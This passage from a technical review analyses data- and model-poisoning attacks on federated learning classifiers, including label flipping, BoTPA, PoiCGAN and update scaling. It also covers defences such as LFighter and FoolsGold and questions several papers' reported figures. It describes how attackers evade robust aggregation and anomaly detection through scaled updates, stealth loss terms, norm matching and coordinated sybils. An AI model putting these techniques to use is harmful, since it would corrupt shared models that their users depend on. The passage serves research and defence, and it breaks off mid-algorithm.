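The attack did far less damage to classes outside the attacked pair. At the default share of 10%, Tolpegin and colleagues report that source-class recall fell by 6.1 to 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.2 to 10.0 points on Fashion-MNIST. Target-class recall rose by 0.3 to 3.0 points. The changes in recall for the other eight classes summed to at most 0.34 points, though gains and losses may have cancelled out.

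These losses don't match those in the table above, even though both sets appear to describe a 10% share. Aeroplanes lose 10.2 points in one set and 6.3 in the other, dogs 7.9 and 6.1, and coats about 20 and 10. The largest standard deviation that Tolpegin and colleagues report for the second set is 1.45 points, which hardly explains these gaps. Differences of a few points between pairs of classes deserve little weight.

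### Are confused classes easier to attack?

Tolpegin and colleagues found no reliable link between how often a model already confuses two classes and how much damage a label-flipping attack on them does. An attacker might expect such a link, and the idealised calculation also suggests one. By their count, aeroplanes, the source class with the lowest clean confusion rate, lost the most recall in four of six CIFAR-10 comparisons, and dogs lost the most in the other two.

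This result is partly due to measuring vulnerability in percentage points of recall lost. Dogs started with a recall of 69.2% and lost all of it at malicious shares of 40% and 50%. Aeroplanes still count as more vulnerable at both shares because they started with a higher recall and lost 73 and 70.5 points. If vulnerability were measured as the fraction of recall lost, no class could be more vulnerable than dogs at those shares.

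The Fashion-MNIST results are better evidence for the finding. At a 20% share, recall fell by 9.8 points for shirts and 29.2 for coats, although the unattacked model mistakes shirts for T-shirts more than twice as often as it mistakes coats for shirts. Shirts still had plenty of recall left to lose, so their smaller drop can't be explained by recall reaching zero. An attacker who chose a pair using only the clean confusion rates could easily choose badly. With only three pairs per dataset, however, the experiment can't rule out a loose tendency for frequently confused pairs to be more vulnerable, though it can refute a strict rule.

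### When the malicious clients take part

Tolpegin and colleagues tested the effect of timing by letting malicious clients take part either only before round 75 or only from round 75 on. By that round, accuracy on both datasets was improving more slowly.

Early poisoning lowered source-class recall while the malicious clients took part, but recall recovered soon after they left and ended at about the level of an unattacked run. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to reach that level. Tolpegin and colleagues cite this recovery in support of their method for detecting malicious clients. The result applies to a federation whose malicious clients leave or whose operator removes them, but not to one in which old false labels stay on the devices.

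Late poisoning made recall swing from round to round. When a round included three or four more malicious clients than the one before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise by as much when their number fell again. The final model therefore depended heavily on which clients happened to be in the last round.

| Source → target | Recall with a malicious client in the last round | Recall with none | Difference in points |
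|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane → bird | 73.9% | 82.5% | 8.6 |
| Car → truck | 77.3% | 89.4% | 12.1 |
| Dog → cat | 57.5% | 73.1% | 15.6 |
| Trouser → dress | 84.3% | 96.3% | 11.9 |
| Coat → shirt | 51.5% | 89.6% | 38.1 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 49.8% | 73.2% | 23.4 |

The average difference is about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 24 on Fashion-MNIST. When 10% of clients are malicious, 58% of last rounds include none of them, so the 7.9-point loss for dogs averages two quite different outcomes and may not resemble any single run. If the ten runs for each pair were also split between the two columns of this table, each recall figure is based on only about four to six runs.

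The last round can't fully explain the result, though. At a 40% share, about a third of rounds contain at most one malicious client. Ten runs would almost certainly include one that ended in such a round, yet the average recall on dogs was still zero. One mostly honest round was evidently not enough to undo the many heavily poisoned rounds before it. Tolpegin and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the last few rounds.

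These swings also depend on the number of phones in each round. With 50 phones per round instead of five, the total malicious weight would vary much less by chance from one round to the next. The experiment shows that a model can quickly learn and unlearn false labels, but it doesn't show that a large phone federation would be as unstable.

### The effect of greater availability

Tolpegin and colleagues also simulated an attacker whose devices are available more often than others. They gave each place in a round to a malicious client with a probability of 0.6 to 0.9. They started the attack at round 75 and averaged recall over the remaining 125 rounds, so the result does not depend on the last round alone, but they ran each setting only three times.

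Greater availability increased the damage when the malicious share was at least 10%, and recall losses exceeded 20 points. Below 10%, it made little difference. When the attacker has one client, this is because that client already takes part in 99% of rounds at a probability of 0.6, so raising the probability further adds almost nothing.

With five malicious clients, the same settings give the attacker at least three of the five places in about 68% of rounds at a probability of 0.6, and in 99% of rounds at 0.9. These results therefore belong with those for a malicious majority.

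### Sketches spread unevenly over ten clients

In the 2020 experiments, every client had nearly the same mix of classes, so an attacker with 10% of the clients also relabelled about 10% of the source class, and the results can't show which percentage matters. Perifanis and Pavlidis separated the two percentages in October 2026, in a federation of ten clients with very different mixes of classes. Their attack is a true source-to-target flip in which malicious clients relabel every drawing of a circle as a donut.

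Perifanis and Pavlidis used a small image network that they had already trained on public photographs and then on 40,000 sketches. The federation trained only the network's last layer, with all ten clients taking part in each of 50 rounds. For each proportion of malicious clients, the researchers drew a new set of malicious clients at random.

| Malicious clients | Their share of all training examples | Share of circles relabelled | Attack success rate | Global accuracy |
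|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 87.9% |

Five malicious clients had no effect because the honest clients held most of the circles, but three malicious clients that happened to hold most of them did.

Xie and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier attack on rare inputs. The attack worked best when the attacker held most of the rare examples, and honest updates erased its effect when honest clients held more of them. The pattern also agrees with the calculation for a model that fits the combined data. But the new evidence for it is thin, because each row of the table is one run with one draw of clients, and only the row with three malicious clients shows a partial effect.

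The attack in that row is also weaker than the calculation predicts. With 64% of the circles relabelled, a model that fitted the combined data perfectly would classify nearly every circle as a donut, but this one did so for only 12.6%. Training started from an accurate classifier, and the success rate was still rising at the end, by 0.8 points over the last ten rounds. Perifanis and Pavlidis also gave the clients drawings that were difficult for the model but tested it on ordinary ones, and its earlier training data included 403 of the 500 test circles. The attack might have done better in a longer run on fresh drawings.

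With five malicious clients, relabelling 21% of the circles had no effect, whereas relabelling 20% of the dogs in the 2020 experiments reduced recall by 25 points. Two differences help explain the gap. The unattacked sketch model mistakes only 0.6% of circles for donuts, so trousers are a closer comparison than dogs, and relabelling 20% of the trousers reduced recall by only 2.4 points. Every client in the sketch federation also took part in every round, so chance never gave malicious clients most of the circles in a round.

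*Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) applies the same flip to models that generate images of a requested class. It uses 50 clients with uneven data, and each attack flips one class to a similar-looking one, such as cat to dog. Because the experiments examine what the generator draws when someone requests a dog, they can't confirm or correct the recall figures for classifiers. In one variant the attacker also oversamples by a factor of five, which goes beyond changing labels.

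### Network traffic

Intrusion detection is a natural setting for label flipping because an attacker gains directly if a detector learns to classify attack traffic as benign. *BRFID* (2026) simulates this with three clients, one of which labels attack traffic as benign. The flip is source-to-target because the many types of attack count as one source class. The clients hold different mixes of attacks, with 60% of each type going to one main client.

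In *BRFID*, each client trains 100 decision trees, and the server combines all 300 into one forest instead of averaging parameters. If each tree has one vote and the majority decides, the 100 corrupted trees can hide an attack only when more than 50 of the 200 honest trees also miss it. The false labels don't affect the honest trees, whereas in federated averaging they change the same parameters that honest clients are training. Results for such a forest are therefore weak evidence about a neural network with the same share of malicious clients.

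Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025) report a closer replication in *WeiDetect*. They trained small neural networks on two network-traffic datasets, with the data split unevenly among 20 clients (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4). Three malicious clients relabelled between 10% and 50% of their source-class examples as another class. The researchers chose the class pairs that the unattacked model confused most. The flip is again source-to-target, but because they tested only the most confused pairs, the experiment can't show whether such pairs are easier to attack.

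When the malicious clients relabelled half of their examples, recall on the source class fell to zero on one of the two datasets under all five existing defences in the comparison. The relabelled examples would have been only 7.5% of that class if every client had held the same number of them. In the 2020 experiments, relabelling 10% of a class never brought its recall close to zero.

There are two likely explanations. The uneven split may have given the three malicious clients a large part of the source class, as happened with the circles, or the defences may have discarded honest clients that held the class. A run with plain averaging would help distinguish them, but Sameera K. M. and colleagues give none for label flipping. In their run with plain averaging under a different attack, which alters features, recall fell from 76.1% to 3.6%. This shows that a class in their federation could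 collapse without a defence, but not that label flipping alone would cause it.

*Federated Learning Under Attack* tests one malicious client out of ten on two classes of traffic, benign and malicious. It is unclear whether the experiment replicates the source-to-target flip. The abstract describes randomly changing the labels of "benign data", which could mean harmless traffic or data that nobody has poisoned yet. The method section describes only flipping the labels of a given percentage of the data.

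The results are erratic. On one dataset, accuracy was 96.8% without an attack, 4.3% when the malicious client flipped 1% of its labels, 96.8% at 3%, 3.2% at 10% and 92.0% at 25%. One per cent of one client's labels is about 0.1% of all the labels in the federation, so such a large drop in accuracy would be extraordinary. It would be even stranger for the drop to disappear when the client flipped three times as many labels.

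The drop in accuracy may have another cause. The accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2% add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave the same answer to every input, choosing the common class in some runs and the rare one in others. The average loss on the clients without an attack was 0.64, close to the 0.69 of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. If the model had learned so little, its accuracy would have depended on which class it happened to favor, and the false labels may have had no effect. The paper concludes that label flipping fails because the server can easily notice the drop in accuracy, but these runs are poor evidence for that or any other claim about the attack.

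### Larger models

Experiments on the plain flip have so far used small models. The CIFAR-10 network used by Tolpegin and colleagues had about 550,000 parameters, going by the layer sizes they list. The sketch classifier had 970,762, but the federation trained only 12,810 of them. The traffic model in *Federated Learning Under Attack* had more than two million, and its results are the hardest to interpret.

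When every layer but the last is frozen, an attacker's false labels can only change how the last layer uses features that the network already computes. If the federation trained the whole network, the same labels could also change the features, for example by making those for circles and donuts more similar. Perifanis and Pavlidis plan to unfreeze part of the network in later work, but their present results apply only to federations that train just the last layer.

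## Experiments that give the attacker more knowledge or access

At a malicious share of 10%, plain relabelling leaves most source-class inputs correctly classified, so an attacker has good reason to use a stronger attack. The attacks below also train the model to give source-class inputs the target label, but most need access that a spam button doesn't provide.

| Addition to the plain flip | What the attacker needs | Uses the current global model? |
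|---|---|---|
| Fractional labels on other classes | Software that accepts fractional labels | No |
| A target class chosen by similarity | Freedom to accept any wrong class | Yes |
| More weight on mislabelled examples | Control of the local training program | No |
| Generated examples | Control of features as well as labels | In some attacks |
| Altered updates | Control of what the client sends | Yes |

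### Changing labels outside the source class

BoTPA, the attack by Sun and colleagues, starts with the plain flip and then also changes labels in a few "intermediate" classes that resemble the source class. The attacker uses its stand-in model to measure how alike two examples are:

$$\text{similarity}(x, x') = \frac{g(x)\cdot g(x')}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(x')\|}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on example $x$. The similarity is 1 if training on either example would move the parameters in the same direction. For each candidate class, the attacker averages the similarity over all pairs of one source-class example and one candidate-class example, then picks the classes with the highest averages.

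The attacker then calculates a second similarity, $\lambda$, from the scores that the finished stand-in gives to examples of the two classes. The attacker labels each intermediate-class example as $\lambda$ parts target class and $1-\lambda$ parts true class. If $\lambda$ is negative, the class keeps its true labels.

Suppose the attacker wants dogs classified as cats, and horses are an intermediate class. In softmax regression, a training step on horses relabeled as cats raises the cat score and lowers the horse score for anything that looks like a horse, including some dogs. The model may previously have classified some of these dogs correctly and mistaken others for horses. Turning either group into cats raises the attack success rate, but only the first group lowers recall on dogs, the source class. Sun and colleagues report success rates and global accuracy but not source-class recall,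 so it is unclear how much each group contributes to the success rate.

They used 20 clients and 25 rounds for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 10 clients and 50 rounds for CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 images of colorectal tissue in eight classes. They tried every pair of source and target classes, ranked them by relative gain, and reported the median and best pairs. Each figure in the table averages the later rounds of three runs with evenly distributed data.

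| Dataset | Malicious share | Median pair, plain → boosted | Gain in points (relative) | Best pair, plain → boosted | Gain in points (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 10.2% → 11.9% | 1.7 (16.6%) | 9.8% → 12.1% | 2.3 (23.4%) |
| | 10% | 11.7% → 14.7% | 3.0 (26.2%) | 10.9% → 14.3% | 3.4 (30.7%) |
| | 20% | 22.3% → 27.3% | 5.0 (22.4%) | 19.1% → 24.9% | 5.8 (30.8%) |
| | 30% | 32.4% → 40.6% | 8.2 (25.3%) | 4.9% → 11.4% | 6.5 (130.9%) |
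| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 13.2% → 15.2% | 2.0 (15.3%) | 8.8% → 10.7% | 1.9 (21.2%) |
| | 10% | 14.4% → 17.4% | 3.0 (21.5%) | 9.2% → 12.4% | 3.2 (33.6%) |
| | 20% | 19.4% → 27.5% | 8.1 (41.8%) | 7.1% → 15.2% | 8.1 (115.1%) |
| | 30% | 31.4% → 43.1% | 11.7 (36.9%) | 10.6% → 21.5% | 10.9 (102.7%) |
| CH-MNIST | 10% | 17.1% → 20.0% | 2.9 (17.2%) | 10.3% → 12.9% | 2.6 (24.7%) |
| | 20% | 12.8% → 15.8% | 3.0 (23.5%) | 10.9% → 18.6% | 7.7 (70.0%) |
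| | 30% | 20.0% → 26.6% | 6.6 (32.9%) | 12.6% → 30.9% | 18.3 (145.7%) |

Boosting added between 1.7 and 3.4 percentage points when the malicious share was 10% or less, and usually between 6 and 12 when it was 30%. Relative increases can make these gains look much larger. On Fashion-MNIST at 30%, the rise from 4.9% to 11.4% is a 130.9% increase, but it is smaller in points than the median pair's 25.3% increase. Only the last row's best pair, which rose from 12.6% to 30.9%, made a large gain by both measures.

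Chance probably also inflates the ratios for the best pairs, since each is the largest of 90 noisy ratios, one for each ordered pair of the ten classes. The median is less prone to this, but the median pair changes from row to row, so the rows don't show how the effect of one attack grows with the number of malicious clients. Sun and colleagues also give no clean confusion rates to subtract.

These gains require many more false labels. BoTPA used two intermediate classes on Fashion-MNIST, three on CH-MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. If a malicious client holds equal numbers of every class, it changes 30% of its labels on Fashion-MNIST and half on the other two datasets, compared with 10% to 12.5% for the plain flip. Sun and colleagues chose the number of intermediate classes by adding them one at a time, on a class pair where boosting worked well, until the relative gain fell. An attacker couldn't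 run that test on a real federation.

The benefit of the extra labels depends on which classes receive them, not just on how many there are. In a control experiment, Sun and colleagues gave the same kind of fractional labels to an equal number of examples picked at random from the other classes. This worked less well than BoTPA, and in many cases, including dog to cat, it made the attack weaker than the plain flip.

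Knowing the global model's architecture seems to matter much less. Sun and colleagues tried two stand-ins that did not match it, a simpler network and a deeper one, ResNet20. BoTPA still raised the success rate, and the matching stand-in was not always the best of the three. The attack also worked on unevenly distributed data (Dirichlet parameters of 0.5 and 1), where the relative gain reached 38.7%.

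Sun and colleagues found a negligible difference in global accuracy between the plain and boosted attacks, but a small loss of recall in the intermediate classes would barely change global accuracy.

The BoTPA experiments also assume that the defender knows nothing about the attack, so they include no defence designed against it. The paper does sketch one, based on comparing how clients' models represent the same images. Honest and malicious clients' models represented an intermediate class in visibly different ways but represented an untouched class similarly. A server with test images of every class could look for such differences and exclude the clients responsible. This might catch BoTPA more easily than a plain label flip, because BoTPA alters more classes. But honest clients with heterogeneous data may produce similar differences, and nobody has yet measured how many of them this defence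 would exclude.

### Choosing an easier target class

A semi-targeted attacker, who accepts any wrong class, fixes the source class $s$ but chooses the target class $t$:

$$\max_{t \neq s}\; P\left(f_w(x) = t \mid y = s\right)$$

The best-known example is ADA ("attacking-distance-aware"). According to *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), ADA uses gradients from the network's final layer to measure how far apart the classes are, and picks the target accordingly. BoTPA also looks for similar classes, but it keeps the target fixed and uses those classes as helpers.

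The choice of classes can matter more than boosting. On Fashion-MNIST at a malicious share of 30%, the plain flip succeeded 32.4% of the time on the median pair and 4.9% on the best pair, a difference of 27.5 points. Boosting added 8.2 and 6.5 points. The two pairs may differ in source class as well as target, so we can't tell from this comparison how much an attacker gains by choosing the target alone. Measuring that would require keeping one source class and trying all nine targets.

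Choosing the closest class also makes the clean confusion rate more important. With Tolpegin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, an attacker trying to get dogs classified as cats would appear to have a 20% success rate before changing any labels.

Liu and colleagues ran ADA and the plain flip against three defences, each on a different dataset. ADA's success rate averaged 29.6% and the plain flip's 16.2%, although the two tied at 8.7% on one dataset. ADA is a model poisoning attack, so its advantage may have come from altered updates rather than a better target.

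### Giving mislabelled examples more weight

An attacker who controls the training program can make each false label count several times. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* tests this by giving every relabelled example a weight of five. Its models generate images instead of classifying them, so there is no attack success rate.

The study predicts the effect with a mixture formula. If $\alpha$ is the malicious share, $r$ the weight, and the source and target classes are equally common, the share of source-class images behind the target label is

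$$\beta = \frac{\alpha r}{1 + \alpha r}$$

when malicious clients relabel every source-class example. With 20 of 50 clients malicious, $\beta$ is 29% for the plain flip and 67% with fivefold weighting.

The table gives results for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, when malicious clients label 3s as 2s. Each figure is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much real 3s differ from the images the generator produces when given the label 2. A lower number means a more successful attack.

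| Malicious clients (of 50) | Plain flip | Fivefold weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 221.0 | 221.0 |
| 5 | 222.9 | 201.3 |
| 10 | 223.4 | 190.0 |
| 15 | 192.9 | 175.3 |
| 20 | 160.4 | 182.8 |
| 25 | 155.7 | 161.6 |
| 30 | 163.7 | 151.3 |
| 50 | 141.7 | 108.7 |

With five or ten malicious clients, the plain flip had no visible effect, while heavier weighting lowered the divergence by 9% and 14%. With 20, the plain flip did more damage than heavier weighting. It also did more damage on CIFAR-10 and, very slightly, on MNIST. The figures move up and down as malicious clients are added, so this reversal could be noise.

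The three datasets aren't three independent checks on it. In every row for the plain flip, the CIFAR-10 figure is between 1.38 and 1.41 times the FEMNIST figure, so the two curves have nearly the same bumps. Separate experiments would not normally match so closely, so it is safer to treat these two as one result.

The mixture formula also fits less well than the study claims. The study states that the two attacks have numerically similar effects at the same $\beta$. Ten clients with fivefold weighting and 50 clients without it both give $\beta = 0.5$, but the FEMNIST divergences are 190.0 and 141.7. The formula treats averaging separately trained models as if it were training one model on pooled data, which may explain part of the gap.

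The same idealisation gives a rough estimate of how weighting could affect a classifier. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the malicious share is 10%, and only the source and target classes are plausible for a given input. Fivefold weighting then raises the highest clean source-class probability that the attack can overturn from 55.6% to about 64%. The plain flip would need a malicious share of about 22% to reach the same level. The benefit is well below fivefold because the study's training program divides by the total weight, so extra weight on the false labels reduces the weight on the client's other examples, and the server does not give that client more weight in the average.

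Heavier weighting was hard to notice in an overall quality score. The study uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. The distance over all FEMNIST classes rose from 28.4 to 30.1 even when every client was malicious. Checking each class separately would have revealed the problem, because the distance for the target class alone rose from 31.7 to 89.4.

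### Training on generated examples

Malicious clients can also train on examples they generate themselves. PoiCGAN, the attack by Liu and colleagues, generates them with a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of two models trained against each other. A generator produces an image for a given label, and a discriminator estimates whether the image and label are a genuine pair. PoiCGAN trains the discriminator to classify real source-class images with the target label as genuine. In an aeroplane-to-bird attack, the generator would therefore learn to produce images of aeroplanes for the label "bird".

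The attack still produces images that look like the source class but carry the target label. Liu and colleagues tested it on photographs of steel defects, power-line faults and material textures, with 20 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The share of malicious clients was 40%, above the 33% limit that Sun and colleagues set, and the attack ran from round 50 to round 200.

PoiCGAN's average success rate was 83.97%. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, but the results section reports an improvement of 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points. The earlier attacks must therefore have averaged about 53% to 68%, which is also strong at this malicious share.

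The comparison may also favour PoiCGAN because its malicious clients train only on poisoned examples, an advantage unrelated to the generator. With six equally common classes and a malicious share of 40%, false labels outnumber true ones by four to one among source-like images. In the plain flip, malicious clients keep their other classes, so true labels still outnumber false ones by three to two. Liu and colleagues say they ran the earlier attacks as in the original papers, and the original plain flip keeps the other classes. A fairer control would have malicious clients train only on real source-class images with the target label.

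One of their experiments suggests that imperfect generated images help the attack. On the texture dataset, the success rate rose to 80% at 200 rounds of generator training, then fell with more training. They attribute the fall to the images becoming so similar to real ones that the attack was essentially label flipping.

Average accuracy fell by 8.87 points under PoiCGAN, to 85.13%. This drop is surprisingly small, because an attack that moves 84% of one of six classes into the wrong class should by itself lower accuracy by about 13 points. Either the model became better at the other classes, or the two measurements do not cover the same test images.

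The tests with defences have a similar problem with small numbers. PoiCGAN succeeded 56.5% of the time against FLAME, which filters and clips updates and adds noise, 70% against RLR, which adjusts the learning rate, and 75% against Krum. On the power-line dataset used for FLAME, the success rates are consistent with 13 of 23 test images for PoiCGAN and two of 23 for the plain flip. On the other two datasets, every rate is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test images. PoiCGAN's lead is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty, but the three rates are too imprecise to rank the defences, especially as each defence was tested on a different dataset.

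Generating examples has a clearer advantage when the attacker's clients hold no source-class examples. *Targeted Adversarial Poisoning Attack Against Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Sikdar, 2025) considers this case for a federation that classifies power-quality measurements from an electricity grid. As in PoisonGAN, the attacker uses the global model to train a generator, but here the generator covers every class, which also gives the attacker an approximation of other clients' data.

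Zhang and Sikdar propose an aggregation rule that discards the local models with the largest and smallest parameter norms (the length of the parameter vector) and averages the rest. Their attacker goes beyond data poisoning by also keeping its model's norm close to that of an ordinary model, so that the server is less likely to discard it. The attack exploits the fact that two models can have the same norm and still classify a given measurement differently. A label flipper would also pass if its model happened to have an ordinary norm.

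### Changing the update itself

The attacks above mostly influence the model through training data. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, study an attacker that changes the update itself. It also has a narrower goal than a label flipper. It chooses $r$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_r$ and a wrong class $\tau_i$ for each, and wants to maximise

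$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \mathbf{1}\left[f_w(x_i) = \tau_i\right]$$

which counts how many of them the model gets wrong in the intended way. In most of the experiments $r$ is 1. The attacker wants one particular picture of a sandal in Fashion-MNIST classified as a sneaker, and the attack can succeed completely while the model recognises every other sandal.

The main setting has ten clients, one of them malicious, and all ten take part in every round. The malicious client trains on the chosen picture, a sandal labeled as a sneaker. Averaging divides each client's update by ten, so the malicious client multiplies its update by ten before sending it. If the other clients' updates are small, the global model ends up close to the one the attacker trained. After three rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still reached good accuracy on validation data.

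Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a server could catch this attacker in two ways. It could test each client's model on validation data, or it could measure how far each update is from the others. The attacker can respond by minimising three quantities at once:

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{own data}} + \rho\, \|\delta - \bar{\delta}\|$$

The first term is the loss on the chosen inputs with their wrong labels. The second is the ordinary loss on the client's correctly labelled data, which keeps the malicious model accurate. The third is the distance between the malicious update $\delta$ and the average honest update from the previous round, $\bar{\delta}$. The coefficients $\lambda$ and $\rho$ weight the first and third terms.

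With these terms, the malicious model stayed within ten percentage points of the required accuracy in ten of 15 rounds, whereas the simple scaled attack never did. A version that alternates between the target and the two stealth terms passed in almost every round. Stealth weakened the attack on the other dataset, which is used to predict people's income from census records. The simple attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to around 80%, while the alternating version kept it at 84% but reached a confidence of only about 0.7 in the wrong answer.

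Bhagoji and colleagues also measured how much it helps the attacker to predict what the other clients will send. Their attacker assumed that the honest clients would repeat their previous combined update. With the alternating attack, this prediction raised the model's confidence in the wrong answer in round 3 from 0.34 to 0.89. By round 4, confidence reached 0.88 without the prediction and 1.0 with it, so the prediction mostly made the attack succeed sooner. It would help less in a phone federation, where the attacker might wait many rounds between selections. When Bhagoji and colleagues used 100 clients and selected ten per round, the model stopped giving the wrong answer in some of the rounds without the malicious client.

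Krum and the median, two robust aggregation rules, did not stop the attack on the single sandal. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Because Krum does not average updates, the attacker needed to scale its target component only by two. Against the median, an unscaled attack reached a confidence of nearly 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The alternating attack worked against Krum but failed against the median, so a stealth method that works against one rule may not work against another.

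Sun and colleagues later added BoTPA's fractional labels to this stealthy attack and extended it to whole classes. The relative gain in success rate was 13.3% to 94.7% under Krum and Multi-Krum, 2.6% to 49.2% under the median, and 2.9% to 63.5% under FLAME. With the fractional labels, they report success rates of nearly 100% under Krum and Multi-Krum. But they set the percentage of updates Multi-Krum keeps to match the percentage of malicious clients, so with six malicious clients out of 20, those six could supply every update in the average. In all of these tests, the attacker controls the update, so the results don't show that a label-only version of BoTPA would get past any robust rule.

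### Whether model poisoning makes false labels redundant

Bhagoji and colleagues claim that model poisoning "subsumes" data poisoning with false labels. This is correct as a statement about capabilities, because a model poisoner with the same clients and knowledge could always send the update that training on mislabelled data would have produced.

They also claim that model poisoning is much more effective, based on an experiment in which they gave the malicious client up to 1,000 copies of the chosen sandal labelled as a sneaker, some with slight random noise. When the client's update was left unscaled, the global model never adopted the wrong label. Scaling the whole update also failed, because it magnified what the client had learned from its other data, which made the global model worse. The model poisoner avoids this by scaling only the part of the update that concerns the sandal.

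This experiment is weak evidence about source-to-target flipping. Copying one picture 1,000 times requires adding examples, which a label-only attacker cannot do, and it teaches the model little about other sandals. The experiment also tracks a single picture rather than recall across a class. On the same dataset, Tolpegin and colleagues' plain flip lowered recall for coats by about 20 points at a malicious share of 10%. A test on a single coat might have shown no change, since most coats were still classified correctly.

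The two attackers also controlled one client each, which favours the model poisoner. At the ratio in Shejwalkar and colleagues' threat models, a comparison of attackers with equal resources would give one attacker a single reprogrammed phone and the other ten phones with false labels.

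## Experiments on defences and what they assume

Robust rules such as Krum and the median treat every parameter of an update alike. False labels change some parameters far more than others, and most defences designed against label flipping start by examining those parameters.

### The trace in the output layer

A classifier's last layer, the output layer, has separate parameters for each class's score. Jebreel and colleagues start from the fact that, as in softmax regression, a label affects the gradients of these parameters only through the difference

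$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the recorded label is $i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model gives a picture of a dog a 70% probability of being a dog and 20% of being a cat. An honest client gets $\delta_{dog} = -0.3$ and $\delta_{cat} = 0.2$. A client that has labelled the picture "cat" gets 0.7 and −0.8. The signs reverse for these two classes, while the values for the other eight stay the same.

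In a large network, the full update hides this contrast. Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network with about 11 million parameters on its share of CIFAR-10, once with true labels and once with cats labelled as dogs.

| Part of the update | Length with true labels | Length with false labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.9 | 100.2 | 69° |
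| Source and target classes only | 23.4 | 64.4 | 115° |
| The other eight classes | 55.3 | 66.0 | 18° |

The lengths in the last two rows don't combine to the length of the output layer as they should, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The angles still show why a rule that compares whole updates can miss the attack. But both updates came from the same client, so this comparison leaves out the differences between honest clients.

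Tolpegin and colleagues had already used the output layer in 2020. Their server subtracts the global model from each client's parameters and keeps only the part that leads to the score of the suspected source class. It collects the resulting vectors over many rounds, rescales them, and plots them in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. A server that doesn't know the source class repeats this for every class.

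The experiments tested the method with 2% to 20% malicious clients, nearly identical class mixes across clients, and updates from 190 rounds. The malicious updates formed a separate cluster in every plot, even when only one of the 50 clients was malicious. That client would take part in about 19 of the 190 rounds, so about 19 of the 950 points would be malicious.

The algorithm that Tolpegin and colleagues propose ends with a plot, and they report no detection rates. They also didn't measure source-class recall with the defence running. Their evidence shows that someone can tell malicious updates from honest ones after nearly a whole training run, but it doesn't show how much damage a server could prevent during that run.

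LFighter, the defence by Jebreel and colleagues, replaces the plot with an automatic decision in every round:

1. The server adds up the lengths of all clients' output-layer gradients for each class. It takes the two classes with the largest totals as the suspected source and target.
2. It splits the clients into two groups according to their gradients for those two classes.
3. For each client, it finds the largest angle to any other member of the same group. It averages these angles within each group and multiplies the average by the group's share of the clients.
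4. It discards the group with the lower score and averages the remaining updates.

If six of 20 clients form a group with an average angle of 40° and the other 14 average 90°, the groups' scores are 12 and 63, and the server discards the six. The server therefore treats a small group of similar clients as malicious. It never checks whether an attack is taking place, so it discards one group even when every client is honest.

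When each client holds only one class, LFighter uses a different clustering method that can form many groups. If two groups have their strongest gradients in the same class, the server discards the smaller one, along with any client that fits no group. This defence can work even if attackers outnumber the honest clients that hold the source class, but it requires fewer attackers than honest clients that hold the target class.

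Jebreel and colleagues tested source-to-target label flips on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with 0% to 50% of clients malicious. They report that LFighter protected the source class at every percentage. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data and 40% malicious clients, the coefficient of variation of source-class accuracy was 0.15 with LFighter and 0.28 with plain averaging. Both were at 0.14 without an attack. The MNIST tests with evenly split data are less informative, because plain averaging and nearly every defence did well there with up to 40% malicious clients.

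### Clients that are too much alike

An attacker who controls many clients, called sybils, trains them all towards the same mistake, so their updates may resemble each other more than honest updates do. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces a defence called FoolsGold based on this idea.

The first experiment tested sybils without a defence. Ten honest clients each held one digit of MNIST, and every sybil held 1s labelled as 7s. One sybil had an attack success rate of 35.9%, and two had 96.2%. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Two sybils made up a sixth of the clients, but they had twice as much influence on 1s as the only honest client that held any. The idealised calculation for a model that fits the combined data predicts that even clear cases change class at that ratio.

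Under the threat model, this attacker sees every global model, coordinates its sybils and may send any update, but it cannot see individual honest updates. It can also get past account checks such as CAPTCHAs. Fung and colleagues exclude attackers who simply scale up their updates, because other methods catch them. They set no limit on the number of sybils but require at least one honest client for every class.

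FoolsGold gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 in every round:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every two clients' totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Output-layer parameters with a strong influence on predictions count for more.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client. If client $i$'s highest value $v_i$ is lower than client $j$'s value $v_j$, the server multiplies $i$'s similarity to $j$ by $v_i/v_j$. This protects honest clients that slightly resemble a sybil.
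4. It subtracts each client's highest remaining similarity from 1, then divides the results by the largest among them. This gives a value $\alpha_i$ for each client.
5. It computes the weight as follows and cuts it off at 0 and 1:

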